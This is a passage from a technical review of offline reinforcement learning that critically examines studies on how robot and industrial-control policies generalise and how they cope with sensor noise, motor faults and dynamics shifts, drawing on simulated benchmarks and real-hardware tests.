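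Weltevrede and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a policy can still perform optimally in new environments when symmetrical pessimism is arbitrarily large. The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained on given Q-values, and it requires the best action's value to exceed the others by a sufficient margin. In real offline training, the pessimism depends on the data, which is rarely regular enough to make it symmetrical.

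Weltevrede and colleagues therefore tried to impose the symmetry directly. IQL trained on expert data from only one shoulder position had a return of 0.49 at new positions. Penalising it for giving different outputs to rotated copies of the same situation raised the return to 0.98. With mixed data, the penalty raised the return from 0.34 to 0.96, while adding rotated copies to the training data instead gave 0.68. They report similar results for CQL. The method works only where designers know the symmetry in advance, and a single simulated arm is a favourable case.

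### A maze with the goal region missing

*Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ada, Oztop and Ugur, 2024) aims to improve behaviour in missing regions by changing what the policy's network learns about states. It builds on Diffusion-QL, an offline method whose policy produces an action by starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step. The network learns to do this by predicting the noise $\epsilon$ added to recorded actions during training.

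Their method, State Reconstruction for Diffusion Policies (SRDP), gives the network a second job. From the same internal representation $z$ that it uses to predict the noise, it must also reproduce the state $s$:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[\lVert\epsilon-f_\theta(z)\rVert^2\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\lVert s-f_\psi(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ predicts the noise, $f_\psi$ reconstructs the state, and $\lambda$ weights the reconstruction term. A further term favours actions with high Q-values. After training, the policy does not use the reconstructed state. Reconstruction matters only because it forces $z$ to retain information about the state.

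In a small demonstration of why that helps, the correct action depended on which quadrant of a square the state was in, but all training states came from a central patch covering 0.25 per cent of the area. Outside the patch, an ordinary diffusion policy reproduced the overall mix of recorded actions, whatever the state. SRDP chose a correct action in each quadrant, though it learned only one of the two correct actions available. Ada and colleagues found a similar advantage on a real robot arm. In both cases the correct rule is the same throughout each quadrant, so continuing the pattern from the centre is bound to work.

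In the harder test, a ball had to roll through a maze to a fixed goal. The training data had no samples from three circular regions of the maze, one of them around the goal. Ada and colleagues report a normalised score of 35.0 for SRDP and 13.1 for Diffusion-QL, an improvement of 167 per cent.

The percentage makes the result look better than it is. With the full data, the two methods scored 204 and 189, so SRDP still lost more than four fifths of its score when the regions were missing. The scores also varied widely across the five training runs, with standard deviations of 28.2 for SRDP and 15.3 for the baseline. The difference between the averages is only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could plausibly explain it. The same SRDP network scored just 1.7 without the reconstruction term, which is better evidence that the term helps.

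The ball is rewarded only at the goal, so removing the data around the goal probably removed most of the recorded rewards. A failed run may therefore be due as much to missing information about where to go as to poor control in unfamiliar places.

### Poor performance and incautious action

Scoring only whether an agent reaches the goal doesn't show whether a policy that failed was cautious. A ball that stops at the edge of a missing region may be acting cautiously, but it scores zero, as does a ball that hits the walls at full speed. In Procgen's mazes, an agent that waits for time to run out also gets the same score as one that wanders without reaching the goal. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to record collisions, speeds, damage or the actions themselves.

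Distance from an expert's action can't substitute for a measure of safety. A robot may fall if it places its foot a centimetre too far forward on a staircase, even though that is very close to the expert's action, but stopping well short of the staircase may be safe despite being far from what the expert did.

Mediratta and colleagues' second set of tests comes closer to separating performance from caution. It uses WebShop, a simulated shopping site where an agent reads a product description, searches for the product and buys something. A partly correct purchase earns some points and a fully correct one earns the maximum. The policies learned from 452 recorded human sessions and were then tested on 500 new descriptions.

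Copying earned a higher average score than BCQ on the training descriptions, but BCQ had a slightly higher rate of fully correct purchases. Mediratta and colleagues infer that BCQ clicked "buy" only when it had high confidence in the product, while copying also bought doubtful products and earned partial credit.

The two measures can differ widely. In an invented example, two agents each handle 100 requests. The first buys something every time, with 10 purchases fully correct and 90 half correct, so it averages 55 per cent of the maximum. The second buys only 20 products, all of them correct, and leaves without buying on the other 80 requests. It averages 20 per cent, although it never buys a customer the wrong product.

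BCQ lost its advantage on the new descriptions, where copying also had the highest rate of correct purchases. So if conservative training made BCQ selective, it did not give BCQ a higher success rate than copying on unfamiliar requests. BCQ's selectivity is an inference from two averages, and counting wrong purchases would test it directly.

### Policies that adapt during a run

Most of the policies discussed so far are fixed rules that choose actions based only on the current state. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, argue that when the data doesn't settle important facts, a policy should instead use what happens during a run to work out which environment it is in.

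One of their examples is a driver who has plenty of data about the main road and little about a shorter side street. Say the main road takes 30 minutes, and the side street takes 10 if it is clear and 90 if it is jammed, which are equally likely given the logged data. Always using the side street takes 50 minutes on average, so a fixed policy should use the main road. But a driver who tries the side street and turns back at the first sign of a jam, losing 10 minutes, takes 10 minutes if it is clear and 40 if it is jammed. That averages 25 minutes, which is faster than either fixed choice.

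Formally, the dataset $\mathcal D$ is compatible with many environments $\mathcal M$, each with some probability $P(\mathcal M\mid\mathcal D)$. The aim is to maximise the average return over all of them:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{\mathcal M\sim P(\mathcal M\mid\mathcal D)}\big[J_{\mathcal M}(\pi)\big]$$

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy for this aim generally depends on what happened earlier in the run, and that a fixed policy can do arbitrarily worse, however conservative it is.

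Their practical method, APE-V, trains several Q-functions and gives each a weight $b_k$, equal at the start of a run. After every step it reduces the weight of those whose predictions fitted badly:

$$b_k'\ \propto\ b_k\exp\Big(-\big(Q_k(s,a)-[r+\gamma Q_k(s',a')]\big)^2\Big)$$

If two Q-functions have errors of 0.1 and 1.5, their weights change from 0.5 each to about 0.90 and 0.10. The policy takes these weights as an extra input, so its behaviour can change during the run without retraining.

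Ghosh and colleagues tested agents on unseen Procgen mazes. After training on 200 mazes, an agent with a single Q-function solved 96 per cent of the training mazes but 24 per cent of new ones. A conservative agent, which used low estimates from several Q-functions, solved 23 per cent of the new mazes, and the adaptive agent, APE-V, solved 31 per cent. With 1,000 training mazes, the three agents solved 75, 75 and 79 per cent of new mazes respectively. Conservatism made no visible difference in unfamiliar mazes, and adaptation gave a modest gain. The gain was smaller still on the usual simulated robots, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to data that is rarely consistent with several distinct strategies.

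In their 2026 position paper on adaptive priors, Ni and colleagues extend the argument to any policy that keeps learning after deployment. They want offline training to preserve memory of the run so far, some willingness to explore, and the ability to correct mistakes. Strong conservatism can push the probability of a useful but unrecorded action close to zero, so the policy may never learn the action's value from later experience. They accept that conservatism fits high-stakes deployment, and say an adaptive policy can still be risk-averse.

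### Trying again after a failure

*FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot arm several attempts at the same task. The arm's policy first learns by copying expert demonstrations. After a failure, the arm returns to its starting pose, but the objects stay where the failed attempt left them, often in positions that no demonstration covered.

The method, Failure-Aware Retry, then uses a value function trained with IQL to find the stretches of the attempt where the estimated value fell most, since the actions there probably caused the failure. For each stretch, it samples alternative actions from the policy and selects those with high Q-values. Ten quick training steps make these alternatives more likely and the suspected mistakes less likely, and the next attempt adds a little random variation.

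In six simulated tasks with up to five attempts, the full method raised the average success rate from the original policy's 47.0 per cent to 63.4 per cent, and in a second set of tests from 52.2 to 70.9 per cent. A baseline that apparently just retries without learning reached 59.1 and 64.9 per cent, so around 70 per cent of the gain came from having more attempts. On a real arm with up to three attempts, the full method raised the success rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points.

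The gains differed greatly between tasks. Success at opening a door rose from 46.7 to 86.7 per cent, while success at poking a cube rose only from 36.0 to 39.3 per cent, probably because a door stays in place after a failed attempt, whereas a badly struck cube may end up somewhere harder to deal with. Hao and colleagues count a run as successful if any attempt succeeds, so the success rate does not reflect harm done by earlier attempts.

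### When the first mistake can't be undone

The case for adapting depends on the price of finding out. In the driving example, a clear side street saves 20 minutes and a jammed one costs 10. If $p$ is the probability of trouble and $\ell$ is its cost in minutes, trying the side street is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\times20>p\,\ell,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p<\frac{20}{20+\ell}$$

With $\ell=10$, the driver should try it unless trouble is more than 67 per cent likely. If trouble means a collapsed bridge, which the driver counts as 1,000 lost minutes, the limit drops to about 2 per cent.

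A small dataset can't establish a probability that low. Ten recorded trips without an accident are consistent with a 10 per cent risk per trip, because at that risk all ten would be safe about a third of the time. Ruling out a risk above 2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 150 safe trips, and after that many the side street is no longer unfamiliar.

In principle, Ghosh and colleagues' objective handles this correctly, because it includes the collapsed bridge among the possible environments and counts the full loss it would cause. A practical method has only a few Q-functions, all trained on a log in which no bridge ever collapsed, and perhaps none of them predicts a collapse. APE-V changes its weights only after observing the result of an action, which is too late to prevent a bad first action. In both of Ghosh and colleagues' main examples, the side street and a room with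 several locked doors, the agent can recover from a wrong first choice.

The same problem arises when Ni and colleagues propose evaluating adaptive policies by their total return over $K$ successive runs, so that the score includes any later benefit from early experience. Over ten runs, a policy that scores 0 in the first and 100 in each of the others totals 900, while a steady policy that scores 85 every time totals 850. Preferring the first policy makes sense if its early failure was a dropped cup, but not if it wrecked the robot, because the other nine runs could not then take place.

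## Tests with noisy sensors, disturbed actions and changed dynamics

A robot can also have trouble in the room where its training data was recorded if a sensor drifts, a motor weakens, or the floor becomes more slippery. Researchers imitate such changes in simulation by running a trained policy and altering either its sensor readings, its actions, or the dynamics.

### Where a fault enters

Suppose the walking robot leans 5 degrees, and its policy would normally request a torque of 10 units. With a false reading, the sensor reports a lean of 5.5 degrees and the policy picks a torque for that posture instead. With a disturbed action, the policy requests 10 units and the motor delivers 7. With changed dynamics, the sensor and motor both work, but the floor is slippery and 10 units have a different effect. In symbols, the three disturbances are

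$$o_t=s_t+\eta_t\qquad\qquad\tilde a_t=a_t+\delta_t\qquad\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P'(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the reading that the policy receives, $\tilde a_t$ is the action that the robot carries out, and $P'$ is the altered rule for the next state.

Sensor noise changes the policy's input but not the robot's true posture. The input may therefore be unfamiliar even when the posture is familiar, and any harm comes from the wrong torque the policy then chooses. Disturbed actions and changed dynamics directly alter the robot's next true state, so they can take it outside the training data even when the policy has read the posture correctly and chosen a recorded action. A constant motor fault is in effect a change in dynamics, since the robot responds differently to the same commands. On a polished floor, a recorded action can be wrong even in a posture that exactly matches the data,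 and a conservative policy will keep choosing it.

The right response depends on which disturbance occurred. If the robot is at 5 degrees and a noisy sensor reads 5.5, the best torque is the one for 5 degrees, but if a shove has moved the robot to 5.5 degrees, the best torque is the one for 5.5. The policy receives the same number in both cases, so training it to ignore small differences in its input helps with sensor noise but may hurt when the robot has actually moved.

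### Smoothing against false readings

RORL, a method that Yang, Bai and colleagues published in 2022, trains a policy to ignore such differences. For each recorded state $s$, it considers shifted copies $\hat s$ within a small distance $\epsilon$ and penalises the largest change in the policy's actions:

$$\max_{\lVert\hat s-s\rVert\le\epsilon}D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

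$D$ again measures the distance between two distributions over actions. A similar term keeps the Q-values from changing abruptly between $s$ and $\hat s$. Smoothing the values could spread an overestimate to neighbouring states, so RORL also lowers the Q-values of the policy's actions at the shifted states. It lowers them more where its several Q-functions differ more.

RORL's tests corrupt the readings with random noise and with deliberate attacks. One attack searches within a small distance of the true state for the false reading that changes the policy's action most. Another looks for a reading that leads the policy to an action with a low Q-value.

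Smoothing makes the policy act similarly in a recorded state and in states near it. This is a sensible response to sensor noise, but it doesn't make the action cautious. A policy that applied full torque in every posture would satisfy the smoothing term. The extra terms cover only states within $\epsilon$ of the data, which may explain why, in the tests by Jiang and colleagues, RORL performed about as well as OSR with corrupted readings but worse after random steps.

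### Motors that deliver the wrong torque

Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, tested what happens when the motors are at fault. They trained BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL on expert data for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, a four-legged robot. They then ran the policies with the executed action changed to

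$$\tilde a_t=a_t+\delta\odot a_t$$

Here $\delta$ holds one number per motor, $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and $\delta$ stays fixed for the whole run. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, each number lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so a motor delivers between 70 and 130 per cent of the requested torque. For Ant, a motor delivers between 50 and 150 per cent.

The faults were random in one condition, while in another a search algorithm called differential evolution was used to search for the most harmful combination. The algorithm started with 45 to 120 fault patterns, depending on the robot, repeatedly combined them, and kept the new patterns that reduced the policy's return. The pattern that survived after 30 rounds was used as the worst-case fault.

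The table gives average returns for the three offline methods and for three online methods, PPO, SAC and TD3, with 1,000 runs per policy and condition.

| Robot | Training | No fault | Random fault | Worst-case fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Offline | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah | Offline | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
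| Ant | Offline | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline policies are significantly more vulnerable than online policies to both random and worst-case faults. The evidence is clear for worst-case faults on HalfCheetah and Ant, while on Hopper both groups lost about 85 per cent of their return. The evidence is weak for random faults. The offline policies lost a somewhat larger share of their return under random faults on all three robots, but they still scored higher than the online policies on HalfCheetah.

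The choice of data explains much of the gap. Ayabe and colleagues repeated the test with offline policies trained on medium data, which covers a wider variety of states and actions than expert data. On HalfCheetah, the worst-case fault reduced their return from 5,536 to 3,281. That is a loss of 41 per cent, against 42 per cent for the online policies. On Hopper and Ant, their worst-case returns were 649 and 1,711, both higher than the online figures. Policies trained on a mixture of medium and expert data came out between the other two. (The printed Hopper average for the mixture is 700, but the three results behind it average 462.)

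So training offline doesn't by itself make a policy fragile. Narrow expert data seems to matter more. Speed may also matter, since the expert-trained HalfCheetah policies earned about twice the return of the medium-trained ones under normal conditions, and a fast gait may be easier to disrupt. The study also can't show how much conservative training contributed, because every offline policy it tested was trained that way.

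Adding faults to the training data did not help. When Ayabe and colleagues applied worst-case faults to the recorded actions before training, Hopper's average return in tests without faults fell from 2,533 to 454. They changed the actions but kept the original next states and rewards, so the data paired distorted torques with the results of the undistorted ones. A policy might learn much more from a log of a robot that had walked with faulty motors, but this experiment didn't test that.

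### Why closeness to the data hinders compensation

A policy can often make up for a weak motor by commanding more torque. If the motor delivers 70 per cent of the commanded torque, a command of 14.3 units produces the 10 that the robot needs. But if the log contains only commands between 9 and 11 units for the robot's current posture, a conservative method treats 14.3 as an out-of-distribution action and steers the policy away from it.

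In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) argue that if coping with a fault requires actions further than $\epsilon$ from the behaviour policy, a method that keeps the policy within $\epsilon$ can't in general learn them from the log. They give a proof sketch and acknowledge its limits. An offline method may still learn to cope if the log contains the necessary actions. But worst-case faults tend to require actions that the behaviour policy rarely took, and conservative training discourages those too.

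Removing the constraint would allow the policy to request 14.3 units, but the log has no rows showing what happens when a motor is faulty, so it contains no evidence that the policy should make that request.

Ayabe and colleagues took policies trained offline with TD3+BC and trained them online for another million steps, without the penalty for departing from recorded actions. The online training used healthy motors for some policies, random motor faults for others and worst-case faults for the rest. The table shows their normalised scores under newly generated worst-case faults.

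| Robot | Offline only | Practice without faults | Practice with random faults | Practice with worst-case faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 13.7 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 12.1 | 41.0 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| Ant | −21.0 | 32.9 | 56.2 | 91.6 |

On Hopper, removing the constraint and practising with healthy motors made almost no difference, so the main obstacle was evidently the lack of experience with faults. On the other two robots, the same changes helped a good deal. The improvement could be due to the wider experience or to the missing constraint, and these scores don't separate the two.

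The additional training with worst-case faults lowered Hopper's score without any fault from 111.1 to 84.3. With a schedule that adjusted the frequency of faults to the policy's progress, that score was 97.5 after 3 million steps, and the worst-case score was 81.5. This practice is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot it requires a long period of trial and error with faulty motors, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. The study also tested only one simple type of fault, which stayed constant within each run. It didn't test delayed actions or motors that reach their maximum torque.

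### Training against a set of possible dynamics

Robust training prepares a policy for many possible environments at once. Designers choose a set $\mathcal P$ of possible dynamics, and training looks for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ J(\pi,P)$$

The inner minimum is a policy's lowest return under any dynamics in the set, and the outer maximum is over policies, so the solution is the policy whose lowest return is highest. If the real dynamics belong to the set, the policy's real return can't be below its worst-case return. This guarantee doesn't cover dynamics outside the set. For example, a robot trained for every floor with a friction coefficient between 0.6 and 1.0 has no guarantee on a floor where the coefficient is 0.4, even though it may need to be most careful there.

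*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to recorded data with a method called ROMBRL. The method first fits a dynamics model to the data. It then updates the policy to raise its return in the model, while updating the model to lower that return. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and updated models' predictions, averaged over the recorded states and actions, must stay within a set limit.

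Because that average includes only recorded states and actions, the limit barely restricts what the model predicts elsewhere. The worst model in the set can therefore predict very bad outcomes in unfamiliar states. Like the HALT state in MOReL, this discourages the policy from entering such states but may do little to help it choose an action once it is in one.

Chen and colleagues tested ROMBRL with noise in the robot's movement. At each step they added a random error to the change in every state variable. The error's standard deviation was 5 per cent of that change, so if the robot's lean was about to fall from 5 degrees to 4, the error would typically be about 0.05 degrees. They call this measurement noise, but they added it to the environment's dynamics, so it changed the robot's true state. The table shows average scores over nine D4RL datasets. RAMBO is an earlier method that also trains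 against an adversarial model, and MOBILE learns a dynamics model but has no robust training.

| Method | Without noise | With 5% noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 | −0.6% |
| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 | 3.6% |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 | 11.1% |
| RORL | 89.5 | 78.7 | 12.1% |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 | 20.2% |

ROMBRL had the highest score with noise, but CQL's small loss is more relevant here. CQL, an ordinary conservative method, lost a smaller share of its score than two methods designed for robustness. However, the test does not seem severe.

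The losses are also less reliable than they look. Chen and colleagues took the other methods' noise-free scores from a public code repository, so the comparison probably mixes different training runs. Most of RORL's loss comes from one dataset, medium-expert Hopper, where RORL scored 24.9 with noise and CQL scored 109.1. If RORL had matched CQL there, its average would have been 88.1 and its loss under 2 per cent. On the medium Hopper data, RORL scored slightly higher with 10 per cent noise (104.7) than with 5 per cent. The low medium-expert score may therefore reflect a failure in training more than sensitivity to noise.

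Random errors of this kind also partly cancel out. If the lean should change by 1 degree per step, independent errors of 0.05 degrees add up to a typical total error of 0.5 degrees over 100 steps, ignoring any correction by the policy. A fault that always reduced the movement by 30 per cent would leave the robot 30 degrees off. This kind of fault resembles those in the motor tests and is much more likely to take a robot outside the states in its training data.

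A further experiment on Hopper shows the effect of the set's edge. With 5 per cent noise, a small limit on the model's changes was enough. With 20 per cent noise, performance dropped under the smallest limit, 1, and recovered when Chen and colleagues raised the limit to 20 or 50. Designers therefore need to know roughly how large a disturbance to expect, and they can't learn from the log how much the world will change after recording.

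Nor does the theory give a useful figure for the protection inside the set. If the real dynamics are in the set, Chen and colleagues prove that the policy's return falls short of a comparison policy's by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{C}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{4\epsilon+\text{sampling error}}$$

where $C$ measures how well the log covers the states and actions of the comparison policy. With $\gamma=0.99$, $C=1$ and the limit $\epsilon$ at 10, the value in the main experiments, the bound is over 63,000. The largest possible return in their setting is 100.

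A harder test used a simulator of a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma for nuclear fusion. The policies had to make three properties of the plasma follow given targets, in an environment that was already random before Chen and colleagues added noise. ROMBRL had the lowest average tracking error at 47.1, followed by CQL at 68.3. RAMBO, which trains against an adversarial model, had an error of 167.6. Such training evidently doesn't guarantee robustness, and plain conservative training can do better than some methods designed for robustness.

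### Stiff joints and altered limbs

Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, made larger changes to the robot itself. They studied training a policy on a small log from the robot that will run it and a much larger log from a robot with a different body. In a preliminary test, they trained a Hopper policy with IGDF, an existing method for such mixed data, then restricted the robot's joints. The policy lost 40.9 per cent of its performance under a medium restriction and 72.4 per cent under a severe one. The losses were larger at every level of restriction when training used only a tenth of the data from the robot that would run the policy.

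Their method, DROCO, is pessimistic about the next state. It trains several dynamics models on the small log. For each row from the other robot, every model predicts where the action would lead on the robot that matters, and the basic training target uses the worst prediction:

$$\text{target}=r+\gamma\min_i V(s'_i)$$

If the predicted next postures are worth 10, 9 and 6, the target uses 6. DROCO's penalty is therefore large when a small error in the predicted movement would put the robot in a much worse state, so it can teach the policy to keep some distance from a fall. CQL, by contrast, lowers the value of rare actions regardless of where they lead.

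Qiao and colleagues prove that the policy's value in a changed environment is at least its learned value, provided the change is below a threshold. In an idealised version of the method, training considers every next state within a distance $\epsilon$ of the one in the other robot's log. Suppose that log shows a lean of 4 degrees, the robot the policy is meant for would lean 4.3 degrees, and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. Training then covers 3.5 to 4.5 degrees, which leaves room for a further change of only 0.2 degrees. The guarantee also applies only to runs that start in states from the other robot's log. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that predictions from a few models can't cover every possible next state, so the practical method doesn't fully meet the theorem's conditions.

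The main robustness test used HalfCheetah policies whose larger log came from a robot with its back thigh limited to a hundredth of its normal range of movement. Under a mild restriction of the joints, DROCO's score fell by 19.3 per cent, from 67.4 to 54.4, while IGDF and another method, OTDF, lost more than half of theirs. Under mild changes to limb size, DROCO lost 42.1 per cent, OTDF 62.4 per cent and IGDF 78.9 per cent. In the last test, an attacker moved the robot at each step to the nearby state with the lowest Q-value. At the largest distance tested, DROCO lost 37.9 per cent and the other two lost 73.6 and 84.0 per cent.

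These advantages are substantial and also hold in absolute terms, although OTDF started with a higher score than DROCO. Since all three methods trained on the same two logs, DROCO's pessimism probably explains them. But DROCO did best with stiff joints, the only kind of change in its training data. Its larger loss with altered limbs suggests that its robustness carries over only partly to other kinds of change. The comparison also left out CQL and TD3+BC, so it doesn't show how standard conservative policies would have performed.

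### A robot that should have stood still

Smooth behaviour is enough to keep a high score under 5 per cent noise, because the robot can still walk as usual. Under a severe fault, walking as usual may be wrong, and a cautious policy would slow down or stop. Average returns rarely show whether a policy did so, but the Ant results from the motor tests come close to showing it.

Ant's reward is 1 point per step, plus its forward speed, minus penalties for motor effort and contact forces. A run ends after 1,000 steps or when the robot falls. If the policy output zero torque and the robot stayed upright on its four legs, it would earn somewhat under 1,000 points. The worst-case fault multiplies the policy's torque output, so it would have no effect when that output is zero.

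The offline policies trained on expert data averaged −1,280 under that fault. The total was negative because effort, hard contacts and backward movement subtracted more than a point per step on average. Standing still would have scored over 2,000 points more and put less strain on the robot. Two of the three online methods, SAC and TD3, also averaged less than 1,000, so this failure isn't unique to offline training. But the conservative training of BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL, which might have been expected to help, kept them to actions that experts had used to walk fast with healthy motors.

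## Physical robots and industrial plants

A bad policy can break a real machine, so researchers usually test policies with barriers, speed limits or a second controller in place. These protections make the results harder to interpret, because a run can end safely even if the policy isn't cautious.

### Pushing and lifting a cube

*Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) tested offline methods on the TriFinger, a robot whose three arms handle a cube in a bowl-shaped arena. In the pushing task, the cube had to end within 2 cm of a target. In the lifting task, the robot had to hold the cube in the air at a target position, within 22 degrees of a target orientation. Each pushing dataset contained 16 hours of data and each lifting dataset 20 hours, collected by running expert policies both in simulation and on six real robots.

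The table shows success rates in per cent for policies trained on the expert data. CRR (critic regularised regression) copies recorded actions but favours those with high Q-values.

| Task | Expert | Copying | CRR | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, simulated | 95 | 83 | 94 | 88 | 3 |
| Pushing, real | 92 | 74 | 87 | 75 | 54 |
| Lifting, simulated | 87 | 64 | 80 | 47 | 0 |
| Lifting, real | 66 | 27 | 57 | 29 | 0 |

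CQL never succeeded in more than about 1 per cent of lifting runs, even after Gürtler and colleagues searched for better settings. This result is weak evidence about caution, because the policies ran on the same robots, with the same kinds of goals, as in their data. And because CQL couldn't do the recorded task, it isn't a good test of what conservative training does outside the data.

Most learned policies fell further short of the expert on the real robots than in simulation. Sensor noise doesn't seem to be the main reason, since simulated success rates dropped only slowly as Gürtler and colleagues raised the noise to twice the real level. The simulator already included delays, so they suspect the gap comes from complex contacts and bending in the fingers and arms. The policies did about equally well on a robot that wasn't used to collect the data, so differences between robots of the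 same design evidently had little effect.

Some offline policies also pushed the cube faster than the expert. The designers had penalised rapid cube movements when they trained the pushing expert, because slow, controlled pushing works better on the real robot. The task reward they describe depends only on the cube's distance from its target, so it doesn't penalise fast pushing. Offline training can therefore lose careful behaviour that is present in the data if the reward doesn't favour it.

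The apparatus provided much of the safety. A high barrier kept the cube in the arena during aggressive movements, and a closed housing surrounded the robot. Between recorded runs, a scripted routine pushed the cube away from the barrier because the expert policies had difficulty retrieving it from there.

### From the simulator to the machine

The TriFinger experts learned online in a simulator and then ran on the real robots without further training. To prepare them, Gürtler and colleagues varied the friction from run to run, added noise to the readings and actions, and applied random forces to the cube. The experts' success rate was 3 percentage points lower on the real robots than in the simulator for pushing, but 21 points lower for lifting. Performance on the real robots varied so much between training runs that the researchers tested 20 policies and kept the best one.

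On the expert data, no offline policy in the table did better than the simulator-trained expert, not even those trained on real recordings. Levine and colleagues argued in 2020 that the popularity of simulator training reflects a weakness of offline learning, since good recordings would often make a detailed simulator unnecessary.

The 2020 study *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* combines the two approaches. It fits models of temperature and humidity to a plant's records, trains the policy inside those models and then uses it to control the plant. No servers overheat during training, but the policy can still learn to exploit errors in the models. MOReL's HALT state addresses this problem.

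### Violent crashes on recorded tasks

*Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2022) used a Franka robot arm for four tasks: reaching, sliding a heavy glass lid, lifting it, and placing it on a chopping board. A hand-written program recorded about 3,000 mostly successful runs. The study compared simply copying the recorded actions with IQL, MOReL and AWAC, an actor-critic method that keeps the policy close to those actions, but did not test CQL.

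One test removed every run in which the lid started in the centre of the table, then started the trained policies there. Copying scored 0.76 without those runs and 0.79 with the full data. IQL scored 0.81 in both cases, and AWAC and MOReL did slightly better without the central runs, so these offline methods handled the missing starting region well. But the test was mild, because the centre lies between two recorded regions and runs that started at the side may have passed through it.

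The arm also crashed on tasks that the data covered. Zhou and colleagues trained each method with different input and output formats, and report that some policies "triggered violent crashes". This happened in 6 of the 48 combinations of task, format and offline method, and never with copying. MOReL crashed in two of the pick-and-place combinations, although its training penalises leaving the data and the team had added an imitation term.

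All six crashes occurred when the policy chose absolute joint positions rather than changes from the current position. Suppose a joint is at 40 degrees and should move to 41. A policy that outputs absolute positions might mistakenly give 70, and the arm would try to swing 30 degrees. The hand-written program moved in tiny steps, so a policy trained to output changes would usually call for much smaller movements. Zhou and colleagues compare this format to confining each movement to a small region around the current state. The format probably prevented more damage than the choice of training method did, and the designers could have used it with any policy.

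### A closed drawer missing from the task data

*COG* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports the best result for CQL on a real robot. The robot arm had to take an object out of a drawer, using camera images. The drawer was already open in every recording of this task. A second set of recordings showed the arm opening and closing the drawer but never taking the object out. Singh and colleagues gave every step in the second set a reward of zero and trained CQL on both sets together.

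When the drawer started closed, the policy opened it and took out the object in 7 of 8 trials. A policy that copied hand-picked successful runs never succeeded. With only eight trials, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 47 to nearly 100 per cent, but simulated tests with 250 trials per policy support it. In those tests, CQL succeeded from a closed drawer 68 per cent of the time with the additional recordings and never without them. From an open drawer, it succeeded 98 per cent of the time either way.

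The Bellman backup explains how CQL combined the two behaviours. Suppose success is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and taking the object out of an open drawer takes 10 steps. If opening the drawer takes another 15, the values are

$$V(\text{open})=0.99^{10}\approx0.90,\qquad V(\text{closed})=0.99^{15}\,V(\text{open})\approx0.78$$

Training on the task recordings gives the first value, and training on the drawer-opening recordings extends it back to the closed drawer. This works only if the two sets of recordings overlap, so that opening the drawer leads to a state from which the robot can continue the task.

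The closed drawer was therefore missing from the task data but present in the full dataset. No recorded run had to contain the whole solution, because CQL could join parts of different runs. In the simulated test without the additional recordings, the closed drawer was an unfamiliar state, and CQL's conservatism didn't help it succeed. Singh and colleagues expect the value of such a state to be zero or, worse, arbitrary. Their success rates don't show whether the failing arm stayed still or hit the drawer.

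Adding recordings can also do harm, because a training method may fail to find a good policy even when the wider data support one. When Gürtler and colleagues added runs by a weaker policy to the real lifting data, CRR's success rate fell from 38 to 17 per cent, although the data still included all the expert runs. Zhou and colleagues found that adding recordings of two other tasks raised MOReL's lifting score from 0.68 to 0.90 but lowered IQL's from 0.88 to 0.68.

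### Cooling a working data centre

Cooling plants suit learned control because temperatures change slowly and a working controller is already in place. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on records from a commercial data centre in China. The policy controlled the fan speed and water valve of the air-cooling units in two server rooms. The operator first let it control 4 of the 11 units in a room, then 6, then all 11.

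Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent compared with the ordinary controllers, and no violations of safety or operating limits, over 2,000 hours. In a 14-day run with four units, the air supplied to the servers stayed below its 25°C limit. It also stayed below the limit during 14 days under the ordinary controllers, so this comparison supports a claim of equal safety with lower energy use.

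Some of the caution came from the reward, which includes a penalty for each temperature sensor in the aisles that supply cold air:

$$-\beta\,\ln\big(1+e^{T-\rho}\big)$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, $\rho$ is the limit and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\beta=1$ and a limit of 25°C, the penalty is 0.31 at 24°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 2.13 at 27°C. The penalty therefore discourages the policy from letting the temperature rise even before it reaches the limit.

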